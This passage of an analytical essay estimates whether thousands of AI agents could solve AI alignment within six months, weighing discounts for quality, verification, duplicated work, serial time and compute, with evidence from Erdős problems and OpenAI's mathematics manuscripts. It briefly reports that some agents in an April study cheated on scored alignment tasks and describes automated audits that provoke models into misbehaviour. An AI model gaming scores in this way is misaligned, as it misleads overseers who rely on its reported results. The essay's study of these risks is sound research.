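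Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about normal science because people have a good record of evaluating it, and he thinks much of alignment research is of this kind. This category can include new theories such as Einstein's relativity, which was a great conceptual advance but made predictions that astronomers and physicists could test. He is much more worried about conceptual research, since philosophers and political thinkers often disagree for centuries. Alignment researchers also disagree about which of their field's existing work is good.

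He also distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging how it was produced. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics or ask whether its authors are competent and honest. People rely on both kinds of evidence when they read a colleague's paper. With AI, they have less reason to assume the author was doing its best, so they must check the work itself more thoroughly. Studying how models behave and what happens inside them could restore some of that trust.

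The most hopeful part of Carlsmith's argument is that agents could begin with alignment research that people can check by experiment, and use it to develop better ways of checking everything else. They could compare ways for AI to help people evaluate difficult work, such as having two models debate a claim in front of a human judge. They could also study the inner workings of models on a scale that human researchers could not manage. People would then have better reason to trust AI with conceptual research.

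This is a good reason to treat the two kinds of research as connected. In the earlier calculation, moving all the agents to measurable work did nothing to find a missing idea. If Carlsmith is right, some of that work would later make conceptual research easier to check. But his plan has to happen in stages, and six months may not be long enough for agents to develop new checking methods, people to confirm that they work, and anyone to use them.

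Carlsmith also expects companies to put a lot of effort into similar problems because they want to automate biology, physics and other sciences. This only partly reassures him, since mistakes in alignment may do more harm and AI research could speed up before companies have automated other sciences. He is cautiously optimistic that people could build an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Even then, someone would have to combine the evidence into a judgment about the AI's safety, which Bowkis and colleagues consider easy to get wrong.

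### The case that alignment looks increasingly solvable

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more optimistic, arguing in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable. During 2025, Anthropic's models improved a great deal on automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into bad behavior and a third judges the result. Simple changes to the training data were often enough to produce these gains. One serious kind of misbehavior fell to almost zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had stayed there when he wrote.

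Leike agrees that this was the easy version of the problem, because people can still read and understand what the models do. He also says that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its research on overseeing AI concentrated on them for much of 2025. But he thinks researchers only need to build an AI that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they have reason to trust, and that AI can then align a superintelligence. They could still understand its work, because it would be working at a human level in their own field.

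He also points out that researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas of alignment. He too thinks volume could make up for weak judgment, and suggests having agents repeat the most interesting experiments many times. Repetition would protect against results due to luck, but it would not help with the ten tests that share a false assumption, because they would produce the same misleading result every time.

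A published reply to *Alignment is not solved* makes a similar objection. It argues that science is trustworthy largely because different groups make different mistakes and criticize each other. If most alignment research came from one model or a few closely related ones, a subtle error could spread through the whole field. People could not avoid this by reviewing only the difficult judgments, because agents make small judgments all the time about how to organize their code, what to plot and which patterns to mention.

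Leike answered that people would keep evaluating the important results for some time, and that once they noticed a shared error, they could instruct the agents to avoid it. He thought most of the small judgments don't matter very much. His answer is reasonable for errors that people eventually notice. The disagreement is mainly about how many errors people will miss, and neither side has measured that.

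Leike's argument is strongest for the intermediate goal of building a trustworthy AI researcher. The question here is whether six months of work will solve alignment for systems more capable than people, and that researcher would still have to do the rest of the work. A forecaster who counted the intermediate goal as success would get higher odds.

### AI labor spent on checking

If people can't read everything, some of the agents could review the work of the others. In the earlier example with 10,000 candidates, an AI reviewer that approves 80% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones would leave 80 right and 990 wrong, about as many as the human reviewers can examine carefully. If people are no more likely than before to accept a wrong candidate, they would accept 72 right solutions and 50 wrong ones, so 59% of the accepted solutions would be right instead of 15%.

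This assumes that the mistakes that fool the AI don't also tend to fool people. If people accepted 30% of the wrong candidates that got past the AI, only about 20% of the accepted solutions would be right. AI reviewers would still greatly increase the number of right solutions people find, but people would have little more reason to trust any one accepted solution.

Experience with software suggests that AI review has so far added less capacity than one might hope. In Newman and colleagues' survey, developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. The tools could still be helping if the busiest reviewers are the most likely to use them. More than half of the developers who answered the question said they now spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem, which is also one of the harder things to check in research.

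Agents can also make their work easier to review. Developers in the same survey found it especially helpful to have authors and their tools do more of the checking before submission. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, recommends looking at what a system leaves for reviewers to inspect, such as code, logs, its rule for selecting results and a record of human help. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could read. Another agent would then test how much these studies preserved by trying to predict the original conclusions from them.

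An agent that reviews other agents' work is not making attempts itself, so its hours shouldn't count as trials. But moving agents from research to review may barely reduce the amount of research that gets checked. If people can check only 40% of the conceptual research, half of the agents producing it could switch to review and people would still check as much as before. Any help from the AI reviewers would add to that. People may also have more time for review, since Anthropic hopes that giving well-defined problems to AI will free researchers for the vaguer ones that most need human judgment.

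### The size of the verification discount

The quality discount already covers bad work that people recognize as bad. The verification discount should cover good work that nobody recognizes as good, and misleading work that people accept and build on. Human research also includes unread papers and unnoticed mistakes, so a forecaster should subtract only losses beyond those in the past 10,000 researcher-years.

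For measurable work, people don't have to read every attempt because a program can score them all. They only need to examine the best methods and check that the agents didn't cheat, as some did in the April study. A good score may still not mean what people think it means, and Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". METR's finding about software would suggest a discount of around 50%, but the quality discount already covers part of this problem, so 30% seems reasonable.

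Conceptual work depends much more on human reviewers. At the reviewing speed assumed above, the field's researchers could check 25% of the 7,500 nominal researcher-years of conceptual output by spending a fifth of their time on review, or 63% by spending half. If they check 40%, and misleading results waste half the value of what they accept, 20% of the value is left, so the discount is 80%.

| Type of research | Central discount | Plausible range | Effective researcher-years left |
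|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable | 30% | 10–60% | 2,625 |
| Conceptual | 80% | 50% to nearly 100% | 75 |

These discounts are judgments, and the one for conceptual work is especially uncertain. If past human effort was split equally between the two types, effort on measurable work rises by about 53%, or 42 trials of 1% each, and effort on conceptual work rises by 1.5%, or one or two trials. The total of 2,700 effective researcher-years is slightly below the 2,850 derived earlier from a doubling of research speed, so the estimate no longer implies that agents do more for alignment than they seem to have done for AI development.

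The 80% discount also depends on the size of the surge. With 60,000 agents, the same human reviewers could check only 20% of the conceptual work, and the discount would rise to 90%. The agents would produce twice as much, but 75 researcher-years would still be left after the discount.

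## Duplicated attempts and steps that must follow one another

After the quality and verification discounts, the surge of 30,000 agents adds 2,625 researcher-years of measurable work and 75 of conceptual work. Adding these figures to past human effort makes sense only if no agent repeats another's work and the agents can do everything at once. But parallel workers often have the same ideas, and some research can't start until other research has produced a result. A forecaster can account for repeated work with a duplication discount. Steps that depend on each other need serial time, which is calendar time that extra workers can't replace.

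### The exponent on research labor

Jones's equation, from which Davidson derived his 1% rule, makes no allowance for duplication. Economists often add one by raising the number of researchers, L, to a power λ between 0 and 1:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ.

If the exponent λ is 1, nobody duplicates anybody else's work, and if it is 0, extra researchers add nothing. Suppose 30,000 equally good agents join a field of 1,000 people, making it 31 times as large. Progress becomes 2.8 times as fast if λ is 0.3, 5.6 times as fast (the square root of 31) if it is 0.5, and 11 times as fast if it is 0.7.

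*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares imaginary AI companies of different sizes using roughly these last two values. It assumes an exponent of 0.7 when a company grows from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 when it grows from 4,000 to 200,000. Each step makes progress about three times as fast, although the first multiplies the staff by five and the second by fifty. It makes sense for the exponent to fall as a company grows, but Greenblatt and Lifland chose these values to allow for duplication and did not measure it.

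The history of technology doesn't settle how much researchers duplicate each other's work. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues attribute the increase to ideas becoming harder to find (a low φ in Jones's equation) rather than to most of the extra researchers duplicating each other (a low λ), though it could look like evidence for either.

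Steady growth makes the two explanations hard to tell apart. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that under steady growth, the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort equals λ/(1 − φ). For AI they put this ratio at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. A λ of 1 with a φ of 0 fits that figure, and so does a λ of 0.5 with a φ of 0.5. But the immediate effect of a surge in research effort depends on λ, which the ratio alone can't determine. If 30,000 equally capable colleagues suddenly joined the estimated 1,900 people in alignment, progress would at first become about 17 times as fast with a λ of 1, and about four times as fast with a λ of 0.5.

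### Shared blind spots

An exponent describes how each extra worker adds a little less than the one before. Thousands of copies of one AI model could also all fail because they lack the same idea.

Suppose agents make 1,000 independent attempts at a problem, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the model has a blind spot that makes every attempt fail, and that without it, each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success. A single attempt still has a 0.1% chance of success overall, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 succeeds falls to 43%.

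The difference grows with the number of attempts:

| Attempts | Chance if independent | Chance with a possible shared blind spot | Independent attempts that would give the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9% | 95 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43% | 570 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 50% | 690 |

The blind spot hardly matters when there are few attempts. But going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 helps only as much as adding about 120 independent ones, because no number of attempts can bring the chance of success above 50%. The duplication discount should therefore rise with the size of the surge.

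Using different models helps far more than running more copies. If five models make 200 attempts each, and each model independently has a 50% chance of a blind spot, the chance of at least one success is 59%, almost as high as for fully independent attempts. Real models would do worse because developers train them on much of the same text.

If AI agents share a blind spot that hides the right answer, they will never propose it, however well people check their work. This danger is separate from correlated errors in safety tests, which can make people accept a wrong answer.

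### How similar the agents' ideas are

In both of Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers (AARs), agents tended to come up with similar ideas. In the April study, this happened when agents weren't given different starting points, but Anthropic says they still did almost three times as well as the human researchers, which means they closed a little under 70% of the performance gap. Agents given different vague starting points, such as reweighting the training data, closed 97%, so a small amount of human direction avoided much of the duplication.

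In the August study, Chen and colleagues sorted the agents' 1,601 methods by type and found that the agents mostly settled on one approach for each alignment failure, usually the one that dominated the published research. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% taught the model to prefer better answers over worse ones.

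This concentration seems to have done little harm. Chen and colleagues found no relationship between the variety of the agents' ideas and their scores. Variety declined slightly during the runs while scores kept rising. Starting five agents from five different human ideas didn't help either. On two of the ten failures, the agents dropped their favorite approach once another scored better. Refining a single approach is often sensible when it already works and each attempt gets a score.

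Assuming the same for the unsolved parts of alignment would be risky. The August agents worked on failures for which published methods already existed, so copying the literature gave them a good start. If no known approach works, agents that all begin with the best-known one could repeat the same failure thousands of times. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge that, in AI research in general, a single AI could match any individual human researcher while a large group of its copies could still do worse than a group of people, because the copies think too much alike. Their comparison of companies assumes that someone has solved this problem.

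Human researchers also duplicate each other's work. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, and fashions in science can keep hundreds of people on similar projects for years. In the August study, an AI judge rated the novelty of the agents' winning methods at 39 out of 100 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, and rated the human ideas at 36 and 41. By this measure, people were no more original than the agents. But the score compares each idea with earlier work, not with the other ideas, so 28 people could all score low and still propose different things. The 10,000 researcher-years of past human work already include a lot of repetition, so the discount should cover only the additional repetition from agents.

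Sharing results can reduce duplication. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents read about each other's experiments, the agents closed 17% of the gap on sycophancy, compared with 23% when they had the forum. The researchers ran each version only once, so the difference could be luck. A forum could make blind spots worse, since agents that read the same results may all pursue the same idea.

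### The size of the duplication discount

Under the earlier assumption of an equal split, 475 of the 950 researcher-years that people can supply in six months would go to measurable work. Adding the agents' 2,625 researcher-years makes the total 6.5 times as large. With an exponent of 0.5, progress is 2.6 times as fast, equivalent to about 1,210 researcher-years from people at the field's present size. The agents therefore add the equivalent of about 740 researcher-years rather than 2,625, a discount of 72%. The discount is 51% with an exponent of 0.7 and 86% with 0.3.

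A discount of about 60% for measurable work, which corresponds to an exponent of roughly 0.6, seems reasonable. The agents can see each other's scores and leave an approach that isn't working, so they should lose less effort to duplication than workers who can't.

The agents' 75 researcher-years of conceptual work would add only 16% to the human total, so crowding is a smaller problem. An exponent of 0.6 gives a discount of 42%. A discount of 50% is a better guess, because blind spots are probably more serious in conceptual work, where agents have no score that they could use to detect a bad idea they share.

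| Type of research | Central discount | Plausible range | Effective researcher-years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable | 60% | 40–85% | 1,050 |
| Conceptual | 50% | 30–90% | About 40 |

If duplication is worse than this, the verification discount could be smaller, because reviewers who notice that 50 papers have the same idea need to judge it only once.

The total of about 1,090 researcher-years is close to the 950 that alignment would gain if its researchers worked twice as fast, which is the speed-up METR estimated for Anthropic. The earlier comparison used 2,850, the labor needed for such a doubling before subtracting duplication. Measurable work rises by 21%, or 19 trials of 1% each, and conceptual work by less than one trial.

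### The longest chain of steps

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for theoretical work on alignment, uses a toy model to explain why the amount of labor can be misleading. In the model, alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four chains of 25 years each, and adding people to a chain doesn't finish it sooner.

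This project takes at least 25 years. In general, if a project needs W person-years of work, has n workers and contains a longest chain of C years, its duration is at least

max(C, W/n).

With ten people, the toy project takes at least 100 years because of the amount of work. With 30,000 people, W/n is only 12 days, but the chains still take 25 years. Once 184 people have each taken a five-year piece or a chain, there is no work left for anyone else. The 900 person-years of parallel work would also take five years rather than six months, since each piece needs one person for that long.

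A forecaster who counted researcher-years would badly misjudge this project. The surge provides 15,000 nominal researcher-years, fifteen times what the problem needs, but at human speed it would not finish any piece of the problem.

Soares was arguing against research that advances AI's capabilities along with alignment. If AGI is 26 years away in his model, bringing it two years closer leaves too little time for the serial chains, even if the same research completes all 900 years of parallel work. The numbers are illustrative, and he says his real view is more complicated.

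Soares expects long chains because of the history of mathematics and physics. Some advances, such as Einstein's general theory of relativity, seem to need one person to spend years rebuilding the basic concepts. Fields also tend to grow up around concepts that are slightly wrong, until a new generation learns enough of the existing theory to understand the problem but is young enough to look at it differently. If alignment needs three such rounds, he doubts that five years would be enough, however large the field becomes, and he considers even 25 years optimistic.

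This may be less of an obstacle for AI agents than for people. A laboratory can start a fresh agent at any time, without waiting for a new generation of students. But each fresh agent has learned from the same literature, and the August agents' strong preference for published methods suggests that starting a new one doesn't by itself produce a new point of view.

### Does faster thinking shorten the chain?

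One reply to Soares is that AI can think faster than people. An agent working at 50 times human speed would complete a 25-year chain in six months, the length of the surge. Greenblatt and Lifland use this speed for a future company with fully automated AI research. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three, leaving a factor of about 17 for faster thinking and better coordination. They also say that the first AIs able to match human researchers might be slower if each step needs a lot of computing.

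The reply is much weaker if part of the chain consists of experiments. Let u be the share of the chain that can't go any faster and s the speed of everything else compared with a person. A chain that would take people C years then takes

C × (u + (1 − u)/s).

If a fifth of the 25-year chain is experiments, they alone take five years. The rest takes another 0.4 years, for a total of 5.4 years. The table shows the longest chain, in years at human speed, that agents could finish in six months.

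| Share that can't go faster | Agents at 10 times human speed | Agents at 50 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 25 years |
| 5% | 3.4 years | 7.2 years |
| 20% | 1.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 0.9 years | 1 year |

Once half of the chain is fixed, making agents five times as fast hardly matters.

The August study gives some idea of how large the fixed share can be. Five agents scored roughly 150 methods for each failure in up to 48 hours, so an agent took about 1.6 hours per method. About half an hour of this was training. Even if the rest of the agent's work had taken no time, each method would have been finished only about three times as fast. The models being trained were small, and larger ones take longer to train. Waiting for people to review results or make decisions would also add to the fixed share.

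A laboratory could avoid some waiting by training all 150 methods in the same half hour on 150 processors. But then no method could draw on another's results, and the agents' scores rose over many rounds as they learned from earlier attempts.

These figures can also be used to count calendar time better. If alignment had even odds of being solved over the past 25 years, half a year of work at human speed has a 1% chance of producing a solution. If agents can fit 2.3 years of sequential work into those six months, the chance is 2.3/(25 + 25 + 2.3), or about 4%. If they can fit in 25 years, it is 33%. This calculation treats each year of sequential work as one trial, so it suits someone who thinks that the need to do steps in order, rather than the amount of labor, has slowed alignment research.

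A solution needs both enough labor and enough serial time, so its probability can't be higher than the chance of having whichever is less likely. Serial time therefore sets a separate limit on the odds, rather than being another discount on the 1,090 researcher-years. A laboratory can't raise that limit by doubling the number of agents.

### Computing power for experiments

Agents also need processors for their experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland examine this limit by comparing three companies with the same total computing power, measured in H100-years. An H100-year is one year's use of an H100, a common AI processor.

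| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of researchers | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to today's leading companies after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| Total computing power | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

NormalCorp is an ordinary AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company with 200,000 AI researchers working at 50 times human speed. Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp, even with the same computing power. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of a year or less. They argue that anyone who agrees should also expect AutomatedCorp to progress much faster than NormalCorp, and their best guess is about 20 times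 as fast.

The argument is a good reason to doubt that a shortage of computing power would make extra researchers useless. But even this argument for rapid progress implies that more than 99% of the extra labor is lost. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many people for 50 times as long, which is 2,500 times the labor, and these people are better researchers. If that makes progress 20 times as fast, the exponent on total labor is about 0.38, and the company's 10 million researcher-years achieve what 80,000 would achieve at NormalCorp's usual rate.

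In their comparison, Greenblatt and Lifland also tell readers to ignore one problem that matters for serial time. A company with 50 years could run a five-year training run on 50,000 processors. The real company would have to finish the same run in about five weeks on 2.5 million processors, which is possible only if the work divides well enough. In practice, a training run doesn't finish ten times sooner on ten times as many processors, partly because the processors have to keep exchanging data.

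They consider the objection that labor and computing power might be like land and water for growing wheat. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows much less wheat, but a hundred times as much water hardly helps. They doubt that AI research is near such a limit, because the computing power available to researchers grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years without an obvious sign of one. A reader replied that total computing power matters less than the number of experiments on models close to the largest size, which has not grown much because the largest models grew too. The reader doubted that anyone could have developed today's reasoning models by experimenting on something as small as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Greenblatt suggested in response that a company could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments close to that size.

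That solution works less well for alignment. A company can choose to build a slightly smaller model if this makes its research much faster. Alignment researchers need methods that work on the most capable systems anyone builds, so they would eventually have to run experiments at that size. The August methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents studied, which is encouraging, but the largest models are hundreds of times larger.

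Nobody has good measurements of how far labor can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe the best attempt to estimate this as inconclusive. They cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. They show that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, a 1% increase in an input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. According to another estimate they cite, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If that share stayed fixed, 31 times the labor with no extra computing power would produce only about three times the research effort.

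An exponent of one third is close to the bottom of the range used for the duplication discount. The range therefore already covers a surge that adds agents but few processors, so computing power needs no separate discount.

Small experiments would not strain a large laboratory. If all 30,000 agents worked like those in the August study, training would occupy about 9,400 processors at any one time. If each agent instead kept eight processors constantly busy, the surge would need 240,000, which is more than AutomatedCorp has. The agents also run on processors themselves, so past some point, running more of them leaves less computing power for testing their ideas. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to coding agents and similar internal uses had grown a hundredfold in six months.

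The agents might improve during the surge by helping to develop better AI. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the resulting acceleration would sustain itself, without more human labor or computing power, only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic employees claim a fourfold productivity gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is too high. Even that gain would amount to only about 9% per point since coding agents launched in early 2025. They expect this figure to rise and stress that the calculation is very rough. Based on this estimate, a forecaster currently has little reason to assume that a surge would quickly multiply its own labor.

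### Which alignment work can happen in parallel

Soares's rule of thumb is that the closer alignment research is to observing how current models behave, the easier it is to divide among many people. Thousands of agents can look for dangerous behavior in different situations or study different parts of a model at once. He thinks a large enough group with good tools might understand an artificial mind this way, but he doubts it will happen in time. Developing theories of what goals and minds are seems to him to need a long series of steps, each building on the last. Much current research is somewhere in between.

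Researchers disagree about how much long, sequential work alignment requires. Leike and Carlsmith are fairly optimistic that people could build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher mainly through work that experiments can check. If they are right, reaching that goal may take few sequential steps. Soares thinks missing concepts are holding the field back, and that a huge increase in experiments would therefore mostly speed up other work.

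The evidence so far is consistent with both views. Twenty-five years without a solution would be expected if alignment needs a long chain of ideas, but also if the field was too small or had no capable models to study. The AAR experiments show that agents can make quick progress on measurable problems, but nobody disputes that parallel work is useful for those.

Even the more optimistic plans contain steps that must happen in order. If each generation of AI helps to align the next, developers have to train a model, test it and decide whether to trust it before using it to align its successor. If this takes three months per generation, they can get through two generations in six months, whether they have 30,000 agents or 300,000.

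## Whether human failures and AI attempts belong in one tally

After all the discounts, the surge of 30,000 agents adds about 1,090 effective researcher-years to the 10,000 that people have already worked. Putting both numbers into one calculation assumes that a researcher-year has the same unknown chance of solving alignment whether people or agents do the work. The discounts only estimate how much useful labor the agents supply, so they don't establish this. Agents and people could be equally good at everyday research and still differ greatly in their chance of finding the solution.

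Human failure is evidence about AI attempts only if both would fail for the same reasons. If alignment simply takes a huge amount of work, 10,000 failed researcher-years are as discouraging for agents as for people. They are much less discouraging for agents if the reasoning was too hard for people. If the field lacks an idea that agents trained on human writing are no more likely than people to have, the human failures count in full.

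### Three ways to count

A forecaster could weight human and AI attempts equally in one tally, so that the surge counts as 15,000 researcher-years. The forecaster could also keep one tally but give AI attempts less weight. The discounts for quality, verification and duplication already do this by reducing 15,000 to 1,090, which gives each agent about 7% of a researcher's weight. Or the forecaster could set a new regime start when AI agents begin serious alignment research, and open a new tally that leaves out the human failures.

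The table compares these treatments, using the earlier prior that gave even odds of success by now. The new tallies use the same first-trial probability and discounted figure of 1,090.

| Treatment | Chance, if a trial is a researcher-year | Chance, if a trial is a 1% increase |
|---|---|---|
| One tally, equal weight | 43% | 5% |
| One tally, AI attempts weighted | 5% | 0.6% |
| New tally, adding to existing research | 10% | 1% |
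| New tally, starting from no research | 10% | 43% |

Dropping the human failures makes little difference in most of these cases. With this prior, they make up about half of the denominator in the formula for the chance of success, so removing them can at most double that chance.

The 43% in the last row comes from mistakenly starting the count at one researcher-year instead of 10,000. Going from one researcher-year to 1,090 takes about 700 increases of 1%, while going from 10,000 to 11,090 takes only ten. A new tally can reasonably discard past effort as evidence that the problem is hard, but that effort has also used up many of the easy ideas. Agents learn from the human literature and can't discover those ideas a second time, so the 1% increases should still start from 10,000.

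With a new tally, the forecaster can also choose a new first-trial probability, unconstrained by any record of failure. Someone who expects AI to have even odds of success within its first 1,000 effective researcher-years would give the surge a 52% chance. Someone who expects even odds only after 100,000 would give it a 1% chance. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the forecaster's opinion of AI.

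A forecaster who starts a new tally for every generation of models will never become more pessimistic, however many generations fail. The forecaster can avoid this by deciding in advance how much older failures should count. If each human failure counts as half a failure, the surge has about a 7% chance of success in the researcher-year count, compared with 5% in the weighted tally and 10% in the new one.

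### Sixty-eight problems from Paul Erdős

Mathematics provides a test of these treatments, because people had worked on many clearly stated problems for decades before capable AI systems tried them. The most useful evidence comes from 68 problems that Paul Erdős, a prolific 20th-century mathematician, posed or helped to popularize. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloging Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). All were open in August 2026, and a human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal.

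The AI systems had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each model got one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. A prerelease version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra's failed attempts cost between $545 and $572, more than the rules allowed. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom initially calculated its costs at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. They corrected for this by leaving out a third solution, which had cost $405.

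They then made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets or a different setup. It eventually solved five problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That is about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with roughly $10,000 in the original run.

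### When more attempts stop helping

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, always for less than $300. The four other models together made eight attempts at these problems and failed every time. Luck is a poor explanation for this difference. But eight failures can't show that the other models had no chance, since that result would not be very surprising even if each attempt had a 20% chance of success.

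Suppose one of those models had a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving problem 74 on each attempt. It would need about 6,900 attempts for even odds, at a cost of some $2 million. Astra's six solutions cost an average of $159 each. A count of agent-hours would credit the weaker model with thousands of times as much work, although Astra would be far more likely to solve the problem.

Astra had a similar limit. It made 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other problems, about three each, and solved none of them. If we apply Laplace's rule to each problem separately, three failures give a 20% chance of success on the next attempt, so one more attempt at each problem should produce about 11 solutions. That seems very unlikely after 172 failures in a row. Most of the 56 problems were probably beyond what Astra could do in this setup.

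More attempts help near the edge of a model's ability. Problems 548 and 571 each took three tries to yield one solution, and Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that spending more finds more solutions. But the benefit can run out. Epoch AI ran GPT-5, a model from 2025, 32 times on an earlier set of mathematics problems, and its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* ruled out that the model would solve many more of them if given 100 more tries.

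Below some level of ability, more hours may add almost no trials. A quality discount doesn't capture this well, because it treats a weaker researcher as a fixed fraction of a stronger one. Two agents can replace one researcher on routine experiments and still have no realistic chance at a problem the researcher could solve. The number of agents in the surge therefore matters only if the model they run on is good enough for whatever alignment still lacks, and nobody knows how good it has to be.

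The same evidence suggests that a better model can make old failures nearly irrelevant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29. A different unreleased model produced many of the solutions, which OpenAI published in a single release. At least five of the 17 were among the 56 problems on which Astra had failed repeatedly.

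At the yearly rate of 1/170 that AI Impacts found for notable conjectures, a forecaster who relied on the human record would have expected about 0.1 solutions to the 68 problems in three months, but there were 17. Thomas Bloom chose the problems before anyone had solved them, so the difference can't come from selecting the successes afterwards. For mathematical problems of this kind, a new tally with a much higher first-trial probability fits the facts far better than a single tally.

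### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, after giving its model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service.

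If every manuscript took three hours, the total running time is about 2,200 hours, or little more than one researcher-year. Even if all 4,000 problems took equally long, it would be about six researcher-years. These figures measure the resources involved poorly, since an hour of ChatGPT Pro may use much more computing than an hour of an ordinary agent. Still, if the results hold up, AI solved hundreds of problems that people had failed to solve, using an amount of labor that would add very little to a count of agent-hours.

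OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, considers such claims unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about a third of the results came with machine-checked proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the share was about 42% of the main results by late November. The share may have grown as OpenAI added proofs, or the two figures may count different things.

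Outside mathematicians have confirmed much less, and nobody seems to have published a count of the confirmed results. The advisory group that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised another 14. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts connected to his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

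A machine-checked proof doesn't always mean that people understand the result. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs. One of them settles the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately. That proof has a Lean certificate, but Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI.

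Even a valid Lean proof may not match the paper it accompanies. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that OpenAI's Lean code doesn't correspond to the written argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code still contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

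Outside experts have endorsed at least one major result that was not part of the October 6 release. OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four known fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematics. On November 10, a committee of five physicists accepted the claim after checking that the Lean code stated the right problem. They said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

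The uncertain status of the 722 manuscripts therefore weakens the evidence but doesn't eliminate it. The Erdős results are more certain because Lean has checked Astra's five solutions and many of the later ones. These results are enough to show that people who rely on a long record of human failure can badly underestimate what a new kind of researcher will do.

### Why alignment may not follow mathematics

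Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a proof is either right or wrong. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* gives this as a reason for AI's rapid progress in the field, since models can learn from their mistakes when the feedback is clear. A laboratory can also run a model's search for as long as it wants and keep only the proofs that pass a checker such as Lean. Alignment has no equivalent tool for deciding whether a very capable system is safe.

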